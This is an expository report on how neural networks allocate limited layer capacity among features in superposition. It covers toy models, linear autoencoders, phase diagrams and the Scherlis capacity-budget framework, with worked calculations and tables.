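# How neural networks allocate limited capacity among features in superposition

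## Before 2022: why features compete for a narrow layer

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers. At each layer, the network's whole record of the input is a list of m numbers, where m is the layer's width. The input has properties that are relevant to the task. For example, a photograph may contain a curve, a dog's snout or the front of a car, and a sentence may be in French or mention a famous person. Researchers in interpretability, which tries to explain what networks compute by studying their internal activity, call these properties features. The number of useful features, n, is often much larger than m.

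A layer with fewer dimensions than features cannot treat all its features alike. Some may get a dimension to themselves (dedicated features), some may share dimensions with others (shared features), and the rest are not represented (dropped features). Most of what researchers know about this allocation comes from toy models, very small networks trained on artificial inputs so that the experimenter knows exactly what the features are. The first trained examples date from September 2022, but the problem they address follows from linear algebra and from results that were already decades old.

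### Features as directions

In a toy model the input is a vector x with one coordinate x_i for each feature. A coordinate of zero means that the feature is absent. The chance p that it is nonzero is the feature's firing probability, and a feature with a small p is sparse. The narrow layer computes

h = Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_n w_n

where W is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Column i, written w_i, is the feature vector: the direction and length with which feature i enters the layer. When several features are active at once, the layer holds the sum of their vectors, each scaled by the feature's value.

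*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when it has this form. The features can be complicated functions of the raw pixels or words, because only the step from features to activity has to be linear. Toy models are built to have this form, but for real networks it is a hypothesis. It is supported by cases such as word embeddings (the vectors that represent words in a language model), where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

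The simplest way to read feature i back is to project h onto w_i:

w_i · h = ‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j

The first term is the signal, and the second is interference, the contribution of other active features whose vectors overlap with w_i. If w_i · w_j is 0.1, then feature j firing at strength 1 adds 0.1 to the reading for feature i. Perpendicular vectors produce no interference, but a space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If n is larger than m, a layer must either set some feature vectors to zero or let some of them overlap.

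Two facts limit the interference that overlap causes. A high-dimensional space holds exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so each pairwise overlap can be small. A feature also interferes only on inputs where it is active, so sparse features seldom interfere with one another. Small overlaps still add up. If k features are active together at strengths of at most 1, and no two features' unit vectors overlap by more than ε, the total interference can reach kε.

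### Overlapping vectors and rotated neurons

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting feature vectors overlap. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used the word for something they saw in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its middle layers had a neuron that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer had no such neuron, and the car signal went to several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues reasoned that this saves neurons, and that later layers can still separate the two signals as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. Their interpretation of this one circuit was suggestive but fell short of a demonstration, and two years later Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no unambiguous demonstration.

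Researchers already knew of polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. Another InceptionV1 neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons can occur without superposition, because each neuron is one coordinate axis of the layer and feature vectors need not lie along the axes. In a layer of two neurons with one feature on each axis, rotating both feature vectors by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The vectors are still perpendicular, so they don't interfere, and rotating them back recovers the original code exactly. Three features in the same plane, with unit vectors 120 degrees apart, do interfere, because every pair has a dot product of −1/2 and rotation doesn't change dot products.

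Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, make the same distinction between rotated and non-orthogonal vectors, and study only the second. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, describes other ways that mixed neurons can arise. For example, a small network can multiply two numbers x and y using neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. Those neurons look mixed to anyone who varies x and y separately, although the problem has only two dimensions and the network has more neurons than it needs. Although Chan still expects superposition to cause a substantial fraction of the polysemantic neurons seen in practice, counting mixed neurons does not show how many features a layer holds. Studying allocation requires looking at the dot products between feature vectors.

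*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a group of features to be in superposition. Each feature's vector must have a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the group, and a single decoder must recover every feature in the group, leaving no more than a chosen fraction of each feature's variance unexplained. The second condition is needed because a layer's vectors could overlap in a way that makes every feature unrecoverable.

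Other fields had already studied related problems. Sparse coding, known from neuroscience in the 1990s, describes a signal as a sum of a few vectors drawn from a set with more vectors than the signal has dimensions. Results in compressed sensing show that on the order of k log(n/k) well-chosen measurements are enough to recover any signal of length n with at most k nonzero entries, provided the decoder can run an optimisation for each signal. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that the embedding of a word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses (the garment, the drawn match), and that sparse coding can approximately recover those vectors. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a later study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the modern notion of superposition partly to that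 work.

### What a linear network keeps

By 1989, the allocation question had a complete answer for linear autoencoders, networks without any nonlinearity that are trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) showed that a single input-output map minimizes the squared error. If the narrow layer has m units, this map projects the data onto the m leading principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and discards the rest. The remaining error is the sum of the variances along the discarded directions. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle, so there are no worse local minima where training could get stuck.

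The optimum fixes the subspace but not the coordinates inside it. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) explain in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that the decoder can undo any invertible change of coordinates in the narrow layer, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. They proved that a penalty on squared weights removes most of this freedom, so the individual principal directions can be read off the trained decoder. The penalty also makes the network drop any component whose variance is below a threshold, even when the layer has room for it.

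If the features are independent and their variances differ, the principal components are simply the features themselves. A linear network then gives the m features with the largest variance a dimension each and drops the other n − m. When the loss counts errors on some features more heavily than on others (a weight called importance), the ranking uses importance times variance. Sharing never helps. The reason is easiest to see for independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and equal importance, read back by the projection above. The expected squared error is

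Σ_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

The first sum is the error from features that the layer records weakly or not at all, and the second is the error from interference. Neither sum contains the firing probability, so once the variances are fixed, a linear network has the same error whether its features fire constantly or are sparse enough to fire once in a thousand inputs.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that in this setting any linear readout, even one with its own weights, leaves an error of at least n − m however the features are arranged, because everything has to pass through m dimensions. For five features in two dimensions, the minimum error is 3, which is what keeping two features and dropping three gives. Spreading five unit vectors evenly around the plane gives an error of 7.5 with the projection readout, and shortening the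 vectors can reduce that to 3.

If the features are not independent but so strongly correlated that together they vary in only m directions, no variance is discarded and a linear layer recovers all n features.

### Two features in one dimension

A single nonlinearity changes the answer, as an example with two features shows. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives four possible inputs. The layer has one dimension, and the feature vectors are +1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. The readout uses the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h).

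| x₁, x₂ | Probability | h | Estimates | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The code fails only when both features fire, because they cancel and leave the layer in the same state as if neither had fired. The expected loss from sharing is 2p².

The alternative is to store x₁ exactly and drop x₂. The best constant guess for a dropped feature is its mean, p, which leaves an error equal to its variance, p(1 − p). Sharing leaves an error of 2p², which is smaller when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.09 with dropping. At p = 0.5, it is 0.5 with sharing and 0.25 with dropping. Shi and colleagues, who work through the same example, guess 0 for the dropped feature instead of its mean. This makes the error from dropping larger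 than necessary, raising it to p, and moves the threshold below which sharing is better to 1/2.

The figure of 1/3 also depends on the decoder, because the comparison includes a constant offset for the dropped feature but none for the shared pair. Suppose the shared readout is ReLU((1 − b)h + b) for x₁, and the same with −h for x₂. Inputs with one active feature are still reconstructed exactly as long as b is at most 1/2, but the ambiguous case h = 0 now gives b instead of 0. The best b is the probability that both features are on given that h = 0, which is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). With this b, sharing has lower error than dropping a feature for every p below 1/2, though the difference is small near that limit. At p = 0.4, the error is about 0.22 with sharing and 0.24 without. The adjustment hardly matters for sparse features. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 can learn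 both the offset and the scale.

The ReLU is essential to all of this. Keep the same code, h = x₁ − x₂, and ask how well a linear readout can do. Write v for the variance p(1 − p) of each feature. The covariance of x₁ with h is v and the variance of h is 2v, so the best linear prediction of x₁ explains v²/(v · 2v) = 1/2 of its variance. The same goes for x₂. The firing probability cancels, so sparsity is no help, and the unexplained halves add up to v, exactly the cost of dropping one feature outright. Making one feature vector longer than the other only moves the split. With lengths a and b the explained fractions are a²/(a² + b²) and b²/(a² + b²), which always sum to one. (In this example they coincide with the capacities that Scherlis and colleagues defined in October 2022.)

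With the plain ReLU readout, the explained fraction is 1 − p/(1 − p) for each feature, about 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. A linear readout of x₁ changes whenever x₂ fires. The ReLU removes that interference when x₂ fires alone, so it errs only when both features fire together, and the frequency of such errors falls with the square of p. Researchers often test for a feature by fitting a linear probe, which predicts the feature as a linear function of the layer's activity. On this layer, a probe would never explain more than half of either feature's variance, even where the ReLU readout recovers nearly all of it.

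## September 2022: the first trained toy models

In the example above, a person picked the feature vectors +1 and −1. Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks would learn such codes through training. They built small networks with a narrow layer and a ReLU readout, and trained them on artificial sparse inputs. Gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts weights step by step to lower the loss, determined how the feature vectors were arranged.

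### The network and its data

Each input is a vector x of n features. Feature i is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value spread uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the other features. The firing probability is therefore p = 1 − S, and in most runs every feature has the same p. The uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice, and Elhage and colleagues remark that an exponential or a power law would have been just as natural. The layer again computes h = Wx. The network's output is

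x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

and training minimizes the squared error, weighted by importance and summed over inputs:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The network uses the same matrix W to write features into the layer and to read them out. To read feature i, it takes the projection onto w_i from the previous section, adds a learned bias b_i, and applies a ReLU. For a dropped feature, the bias can supply the best constant guess, which is the feature's mean, p/2. When the network does represent a feature, a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU as a baseline. The ReLU version has become a standard test case, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still uses it, with equal importance for all features.

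### What training produced

The n-by-n matrix WᵀW contains everything that matters about the arrangement. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths ‖w_i‖², and its other entries are the dot products between feature vectors. Elhage and colleagues reduced it to two numbers per feature. The length ‖w_i‖ shows whether the network represents feature i at all, because after training it is usually close to 1 or close to 0. The second number shows whether the feature shares its direction:

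Σ_{j≠i} (ŵ_i · w_j)²

Here ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length 1. The sum is zero if every other feature vector is perpendicular to w_i. If it reaches 1, some combination of other features can change the reading along w_i as much as feature i can.

The main run had n = 20 features, m = 5 dimensions and importance I_i = 0.7^i, so each feature is 30% less important than the one before it, and the last is about a thousandth as important as the first. When every feature is always active (p = 1), the network behaves like the linear baseline and gives each of the five most important features its own dimension. The other fifteen get zero vectors and biases equal to their means. As p falls, the less important features begin to share dimensions, first in antipodal pairs (two vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions), while the most important features keep their own. At very low p, every feature shares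 dimensions, some overlaps are positive, and negative biases appear with them.

Elhage and colleagues describe the result of a larger run, with n = 80, m = 20 and importance 0.9^i, as essentially a rescaled version of the same result. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results from an early draft of the paper.

A toy model with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance represents more features as the inputs become sparser. With dense inputs, it gives the two most important features perpendicular vectors and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents the top four as two antipodal pairs and still drops the fifth. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

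### Benefit and interference

For the network without a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues adapted a result by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli on how linear networks learn. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)²

This is the error formula from the previous section with importances added. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls the first sum feature benefit, since it shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second interference. The blog post *some notes on the mathematics of toy autoencoding problems* questions the formula's assumption that the features' matrix of second moments is the identity. The raw inputs violate this assumption because all features are nonnegative, so the product of two different features averages p²/4 instead of zero. In the version with a bias, however, the bias absorbs the means, leaving the covariance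 matrix. For independent features with equal p, this matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the formula still holds.

To see what the ReLU changes, Elhage and colleagues grouped the inputs by how many features are active:

L = Sⁿ L₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿ L_n

L_k collects the losses on inputs with exactly k active features. L₀ only penalizes positive biases. The important term for sparse data is L₁:

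L₁ = Σ_i ∫ I_i (x_i − ReLU(‖w_i‖² x_i + b_i))² dx_i + Σ_{i≠j} ∫ I_j ReLU((w_i · w_j) x_i + b_j)² dx_i

with each integral running from 0 to 1. The two sums are again benefit and interference, but the interference now sits inside a ReLU. As in the two-feature example, a negative overlap then costs nothing while only one feature is active, provided the bias is not positive. This is why the first shared features come in antipodal pairs. A small positive overlap can also be free if b_j is negative enough to cancel it.

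Negative biases also lower the true signal. With a bias of −β, stretching the feature vector to a squared length of 1 + β restores an input of 1 exactly, but a weaker input x comes out as x − β(1 − x), or as zero if that is negative. The vectors in the pentagon solutions are stretched in this way and lie slightly outside the unit circle.

The share of the loss that L₁ accounts for depends on both n and p. With 20 features and p = 0.01, about 17% of inputs have exactly one active feature and under 2% have more. With p = 0.1, those shares are 27% and 61%. Even when several features are active, two of them interfere with each other only if their vectors overlap. Each feature in an antipodal pair overlaps only with its partner, which is active with probability p regardless of how many features the layer holds.

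### Fractions of a dimension

To count how many features a network packs in, Elhage and colleagues removed the differences between them. They gave n = 400 features equal importance and equal p, used m = 30 dimensions, and varied p. The sum of all squared entries of W, called the squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖²_F, equals the sum of the squared lengths ‖w_i‖². Since those lengths are close to 1 or 0, it roughly counts the represented features. The number of dimensions per feature is then

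D* = m / ‖W‖²_F

A linear network would give D* = 1 at every level of sparsity. In the trained ReLU networks, D* stays near 1 at first, then falls as the features become sparser and levels off at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. On this plateau the features form antipodal pairs, so 30 dimensions hold about 60 features. The total number of features, n, hardly matters as long as it is much larger than m, and doubling m doubles the number of features represented.

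D* is an average over the whole layer. For a single feature, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

where the sum now includes j = i. This is the quantity called capacity, C_i, in the rest of this report. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. A dedicated feature has D_i = 1, and a dropped feature counts as 0.

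Plotted one by one, the 400 features cluster at a few simple fractions. For vectors of length 1, the arithmetic is short:

| Arrangement | Vectors | Dimensions | Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)² | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 5/2 | 2/5 |

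Elhage and colleagues also found features at 0 and at 3/8, the value for eight vectors arranged as a square antiprism (a cube with one face turned by 45 degrees). They compared these shapes to the arrangements of mutually repelling charges on a sphere. Features do not cluster at 1, although D* has a plateau there. With dense, identical features, any 30-dimensional subspace of the inputs gives the same loss, so training does not tend to align the learned subspace with individual features, and each feature ends up with a small part of many dimensions.

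In every row of the table, D_i is the number of dimensions divided by the number of vectors, so the fractions in each shape add up to the dimensions it occupies. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the total over all features is m when the vectors are "packed efficiently" in some sense. Fred Zhang, a theorist at Berkeley, explained this in a comment published with the paper. D_i resembles the leverage score, which measures how much one row contributes to a matrix in numerical linear algebra. Leverage scores add up to the rank of the matrix, which here is m, and D_i equals the leverage score when the vectors are spread evenly over all directions.

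The clusters are not equally sharp in every run. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later reported that the clusters become cleaner when more features compete for the layer and when training lasts longer. The exact fractions also depend on the features being identical. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues started with a regular pentagon of five features with p = 0.05 and varied the firing probability of one of them. When that feature fired more often, its neighbours moved away and it gained capacity. When it fired less often, they moved closer and it lost capacity. This change was smooth until the feature fired about 2.5 times less often than the others, at which point the pentagon changed abruptly into two antipodal pairs and the fifth feature dropped to zero.

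### The phase diagram

To map the boundaries between outcomes, Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied that of the second, which they call the extra feature, from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the firing probability of both features together, from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. The resulting map has three regions. When the extra feature is much less important than the first, the network represents only the first, and when it is much more important, the network represents only the extra feature. In the region between, the two features share the dimension, and this region widens as the features become sparser.

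They compared this map with a calculation that considers only three possible weight settings. Another blog post, *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization*, works out the expected losses for a network without biases. When its penalty on large weights is set to zero, they are:

| Weights W | Outcome for the extra feature | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | dropped | Ip/3 |
| [0, 1] | dedicated | p/3 |
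| [1, −1] | shared | (1 + I)p²/6 |

The term p/3 is the average square of a feature, which is the error from always reading it as zero. When both features fire, the shared code makes each reading too low by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6.

Comparing the three losses shows that sharing is best when

p/(2 − p) < I < (2 − p)/p

At p = 0.5, the features share the dimension if the extra one is between a third and three times as important as the first. At p = 0.1, the range runs from 1/19 to 19, which is wider than the whole map. At each boundary two loss curves cross, so the best weight for the extra feature jumps, for example from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, the physics term for transitions such as melting.

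The same formulas explain why sharing starts with the less important features in the larger runs. If features with importances a and b form a pair, interference adds (a + b)p²/6 to the loss. A sixth feature that has to share with one of five represented features therefore adds the least interference if it joins the least important of them. Pairing gives a lower loss than dropping the weaker feature, b, when p < 2b/(a + b). With importance 0.7^i, pairing the sixth feature with the fifth lowers the loss once p is below about 0.82, but pairing it with the first does so only below about 0.29.

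For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four arrangements. The network can drop the extra feature, drop one of the other two, pair the extra feature with one of them in a single dimension, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. With the bias-free formulas, the losses are, in that order, Ip/3, p/3, (1 + I)p²/6 and p²/3. If I is above 1, the extra feature gets its own dimension and the other two share. If I is below 1, the extra feature shares a dimension when p < 2I/(1 + I), and otherwise the network drops it. How the network treats a feature thus depends on how it can arrange the others. Here it can free a dimension for the extra feature by making the other two share, which was not possible in the one-dimensional case.

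The comparison leaves out the triangle, in which all three features share both dimensions. With equal importance, vectors of length 1 and no biases, the triangle's loss is 3p²/8 + p³/8. This is slightly worse than p²/3, so the omission doesn't change the result in that case.

The calculated and trained maps agree in outline, but neither establishes which solution is best. Shi and colleagues point out that the trained maps show the solutions that training reached, while the calculations cover only selected candidates. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* retrained the two-feature case and got a noisy map that did not match the calculated one perfectly. The Redwood group also found that the maps look quite different when other activation functions replace the ReLU.

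### The exact loss for two features

In another comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, calculated the expected loss exactly for any pair of weights w₁ and w₂, not just a few candidates, leaving out the biases. The zeros in the data and the kink in the ReLU make the integral look awkward. McGrath represented the zeros with delta functions, which concentrate probability at a single point, and replaced the ReLU by integrating only over the region where its input is positive.

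Many of the exact minima resemble the three candidates, though their weights are not exactly 0, 1 or −1. McGrath also found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had not considered. When both features are important and fire often, the best weights can be close to w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, so the two vectors point the same way. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

*Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (Gerraty, 2023) gives the full derivation for equal importance. The minima are either an aligned solution with both weights at 1/√2 or an antipodal pair with squared length (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p), which is slightly above 1 for sparse features. Their losses are equal at a sparsity of about 0.418, so the antipodal pair has the lower loss when p is below about 0.58, whereas in the comparison of three candidates, sharing is better for every p below 1.

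In the aligned solution, both readings equal the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the two features cannot be told apart. The expected loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is the variance of one feature. Storing one feature perfectly and guessing the mean of the other gives the same loss, but a network without biases cannot make that guess. At least part of the confused regime's advantage therefore comes from the missing biases. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained have biases, and for those networks the two options give equal loss when the features are equally important.

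D_i also doesn't distinguish the aligned solution from an antipodal pair. Each feature has D_i = 1/2 in both cases, because the formula squares the dot products and so loses their sign. Yet when the features are sparse, the model can recover both nearly perfectly from the antipodal pair but neither from the aligned one. D* separates the two arrangements, with a value of 1 for the aligned pair and 1/2 for an antipodal pair of unit vectors.

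McGrath's calculation also shows that not every transition is sharp. The switch between the antipodal and aligned solutions appears to be a jump, but elsewhere in the map the best weights change smoothly with sparsity. This explains a blurred area in the trained diagram near the point where the three regions meet. For some settings the loss has two minima, and McGrath suggested that switching between them could explain the sudden jumps seen during training.

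### Why capacities stop at 0 and 1

In the run with 20 features, each feature is 30% less important than the one before it. At moderate sparsity, capacity falls less gradually than importance. The most important features have a capacity of 1, the least important have 0, and only those in between share dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues recorded this pattern without explaining it. The split into benefit and interference shows that representing a feature helps and that overlap hurts, but not why so many features end up exactly at one limit or the other. The candidate calculations can't show this either, because every candidate already has its features dropped, paired or dedicated. McGrath's loss lets the weights vary freely, but only for two features. D_i describes an allocation once training has produced it, but can't predict one from the features' importance and sparsity. Elhage and colleagues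 wrote that they were far from a comprehensive theory for unequal features, and they suspected that the neat shapes were at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

A month later, Scherlis and colleagues called the pattern "pinning." They explained it by treating capacity as a limited resource, where each feature's share depends on how much giving it slightly more capacity would lower the loss.

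## October 2022: capacity as a budget and the marginal return to each feature

To treat capacity as a budget, Scherlis and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, needed a measure of each feature's capacity that sums to at most m, and a way to calculate how much the loss falls when one feature gets slightly more capacity.

### The definition of capacity

The capacity of feature i is

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

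where the sum runs over all n features, including i itself. This is the dimensionality D_i from the September toy models, with numerator and denominator both multiplied by ‖w_i‖².

The denominator is ‖w_i‖⁴ plus other squares, so C_i lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 exactly when w_i is perpendicular to every other feature vector. For a zero vector the formula gives 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0 because a vector's capacity almost always falls to 0 as the vector shrinks towards zero. The numerator falls with the fourth power of the vector's length, while the denominator falls only with the square. The exception is a vector perpendicular to all the others, which keeps a capacity of 1 at any nonzero length.

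Capacity depends on lengths as well as angles. Rotating all the vectors together, or multiplying them all by the same number, changes nothing. Lengthening w_i alone raises C_i and lowers the capacity of every feature whose vector overlaps with it. For two features in one dimension, with vectors of lengths a and b, the formula gives

C₁ = a²/(a² + b²) and C₂ = b²/(a² + b²)

Changing the lengths moves capacity from one feature to the other, but the total stays at 1.

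### Capacity as a squared correlation

These two fractions appeared earlier as the shares of variance that a linear readout explains. The same interpretation holds for any number of features, provided they are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. Projecting the layer's activity onto w_i gives the reading

y_i = Σ_j (w_i · w_j) x_j

The covariance of y_i with x_i is ‖w_i‖², and the variance of y_i is Σ_j (w_i · w_j)². Their squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, which equals C_i. So if a feature has capacity 0.75, y_i, suitably rescaled, explains three quarters of the variance of x_i.

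If the variances σ_j² are unequal, the squared correlation instead equals the capacity computed from the rescaled vectors σ_j w_j. A feature that varies more therefore takes up more capacity than its vector alone would indicate.

The projection onto w_i is also not always the best linear readout. Two unit vectors 60 degrees apart in a plane have a dot product of 1/2, so each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Yet solving two linear equations recovers both features exactly. Scherlis and colleagues suggested an alternative definition of capacity that seemed to correspond to the best linear readout, though they had not checked the algebra. It does correspond, because the alternative is the leverage score that Fred Zhang had compared with dimensionality a month earlier.

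### Why the total is at most m

The two vectors at 60 degrees have a total capacity of 1.6, although the plane has two dimensions. The total can be less than m, but it can't exceed m. Scherlis and colleagues gave two proofs of this bound, and Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give a shorter one in *Spectral Superposition*.

Write F for the m-by-m matrix WWᵀ, and assume that the feature vectors span the whole layer, so that F has an inverse. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

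‖w_i‖⁴ ≤ (w_iᵀ F w_i)(w_iᵀ F⁻¹ w_i)

The first factor on the right is Σ_j (w_i · w_j)², the denominator of C_i. Dividing by it leaves

C_i ≤ w_iᵀ F⁻¹ w_i

The right-hand side is the leverage score, the share of variance that the best linear readout explains. The inequality holds because the projection can't explain more variance than the best readout. The leverage scores of all the features add up to the trace of F⁻¹F, which is m because F⁻¹F is the m-by-m identity matrix. If the vectors span fewer than m dimensions, the same argument with a pseudo-inverse gives a smaller total, the rank of W.

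### Defining the marginal return

The marginal return to feature i is −∂L/∂C_i, the fall in loss per extra unit of capacity. This derivative is defined only once we specify what stays fixed while C_i changes. The n capacities do not determine the m × n entries of W, so Scherlis and colleagues put whatever else is needed to specify W into a set of extra parameters S and write the loss as L(C₁, …, C_n, S). But different choices of S can give different derivatives at the same weights.

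The linear network with two equally important features in one dimension shows the problem. Its loss is

L = (1 − a²)² + (1 − b²)² + 2a²b²

Take a = b = 1, so both features have capacity 1/2. In one dimension, any increase in C₁ is matched by a decrease in C₂. Suppose first that S is the total squared length s = a² + b². Then a² = sC₁ and b² = s(1 − C₁), and the loss simplifies to 2 − 2s + s², which doesn't contain C₁, so the marginal return is 0. Now suppose that S is a². Raising C₁ then means shortening the other vector, and the loss is 2 − 2a²/C₁ + a⁴/C₁². At the same weights, its derivative with respect to C₁ is −8, so the marginal return is 8.

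Scherlis and colleagues remove the ambiguity by minimising over S first. For each list of capacities, they find the lowest loss that any matching weight matrix achieves:

L(C₁, …, C_n) = min over S of L(C₁, …, C_n, S)

They differentiate only after that. In the example, the best total squared length is s = 1 for every value of C₁, so the loss is always 1 and both choices of S give a return of 0. More generally, when S is at a smooth minimum, a small change in S has no first-order effect on the loss, so it does not matter which parameters one holds fixed. Economists call this the envelope theorem.

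This step also accounts for the sign of the overlap, which does not affect capacity. The sign is part of S, so the minimisation gives whichever arrangement has the lower loss.

### The three conditions for the best allocation

If extra capacity never raises the loss, an optimal allocation can use the whole budget. The problem is then to minimise L(C₁, …, C_n) with each C_i between 0 and 1 and the C_i summing to m.

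If r_i is the marginal return to feature i, moving a small amount δ of capacity from feature j to feature i changes the loss by δ(r_j − r_i). At the best allocation, no possible transfer lowers the loss. Capacity can move in either direction between two shared features, so all shared features must have the same return, called the threshold return, μ. A dropped feature can only gain capacity, so its return must be at most μ, while a dedicated feature can only lose capacity, so its return must be at least μ.

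| Outcome | Capacity | Condition on the marginal return |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | C_i = 0 | −∂L/∂C_i ≤ μ |
| Shared | 0 < C_i < 1 | −∂L/∂C_i = μ |
| Dedicated | C_i = 1 | −∂L/∂C_i ≥ μ |

Scherlis and colleagues obtain the same conditions by adding μ(Σ_i C_i − m) to the loss and setting the derivative to zero for every feature whose capacity is not at a limit. The Lagrange multiplier μ is the rate at which the lowest achievable loss would fall if the budget grew slightly. When every feature is either dropped or dedicated, μ can be any number between the highest return among the dropped features and the lowest among the dedicated ones.

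### A budget of two dimensions

Consider four features in a layer with m = 2, and suppose that each feature's return depends only on its own capacity:

| Feature | Marginal return | At capacity 0 | At capacity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 − 2C₁ | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 − 2C₂ | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 − 2C₃ | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 − C₄ | 2 | 1 |

One way to find the best allocation is to assign capacity in small amounts, always to the feature with the highest current return. Feature 1 gets a whole dimension first, because its return never drops below 6 and no other feature's return exceeds 4. Feature 2 is next, until its return falls to 3 at C₂ = 0.5 and equals that of feature 3. From then on the two get equal amounts, because their returns fall at the same rate. The budget runs out at C₂ = 0.75 and C₃ = 0.25, where both returns equal μ = 2.5. Feature 4 gets nothing because its return is at most 2.

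The areas under the return curves add up to the total fall in loss, which is 10.125 for this allocation. The loss falls by 10 if features 1 and 2 get one dimension each, and by only 7.625 if every feature gets half a dimension.

The same procedure works for other widths:

| m | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | C₄ | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | between 4 and 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 |
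| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | at most 1 |

As the layer widens, μ falls, and features go from being dropped to sharing dimensions to having dimensions of their own. Widening the layer from two dimensions to three lowers the loss by about 2.04, which is between the values of μ at those two widths.

This explains why capacity stopped at 1 or 0 in the September run with 20 features while importance kept changing. A feature's return ranges from its value at capacity 0 to its value at capacity 1, and the feature shares dimensions only if μ falls inside that range. Raising the feature's importance moves the range up. The feature has zero capacity while the whole range is below μ. Once the whole range is above μ, it has a full dimension, and further importance doesn't change its capacity. More features share dimensions when returns fall steeply, because each range is wider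 and more likely to include μ.

### Increasing returns

In this example, each unit of capacity is worth less than the one before. Scherlis and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which a feature's return grows as it gets more capacity. If two features have returns 2 + 2C₁ and 1 + 2C₂ and share a budget of 1, their returns are equal at 2.5 when C₁ = 0.25 and C₂ = 0.75.

| C₁ | C₂ | Return to feature 1 | Return to feature 2 | Total fall in loss |
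|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.875 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

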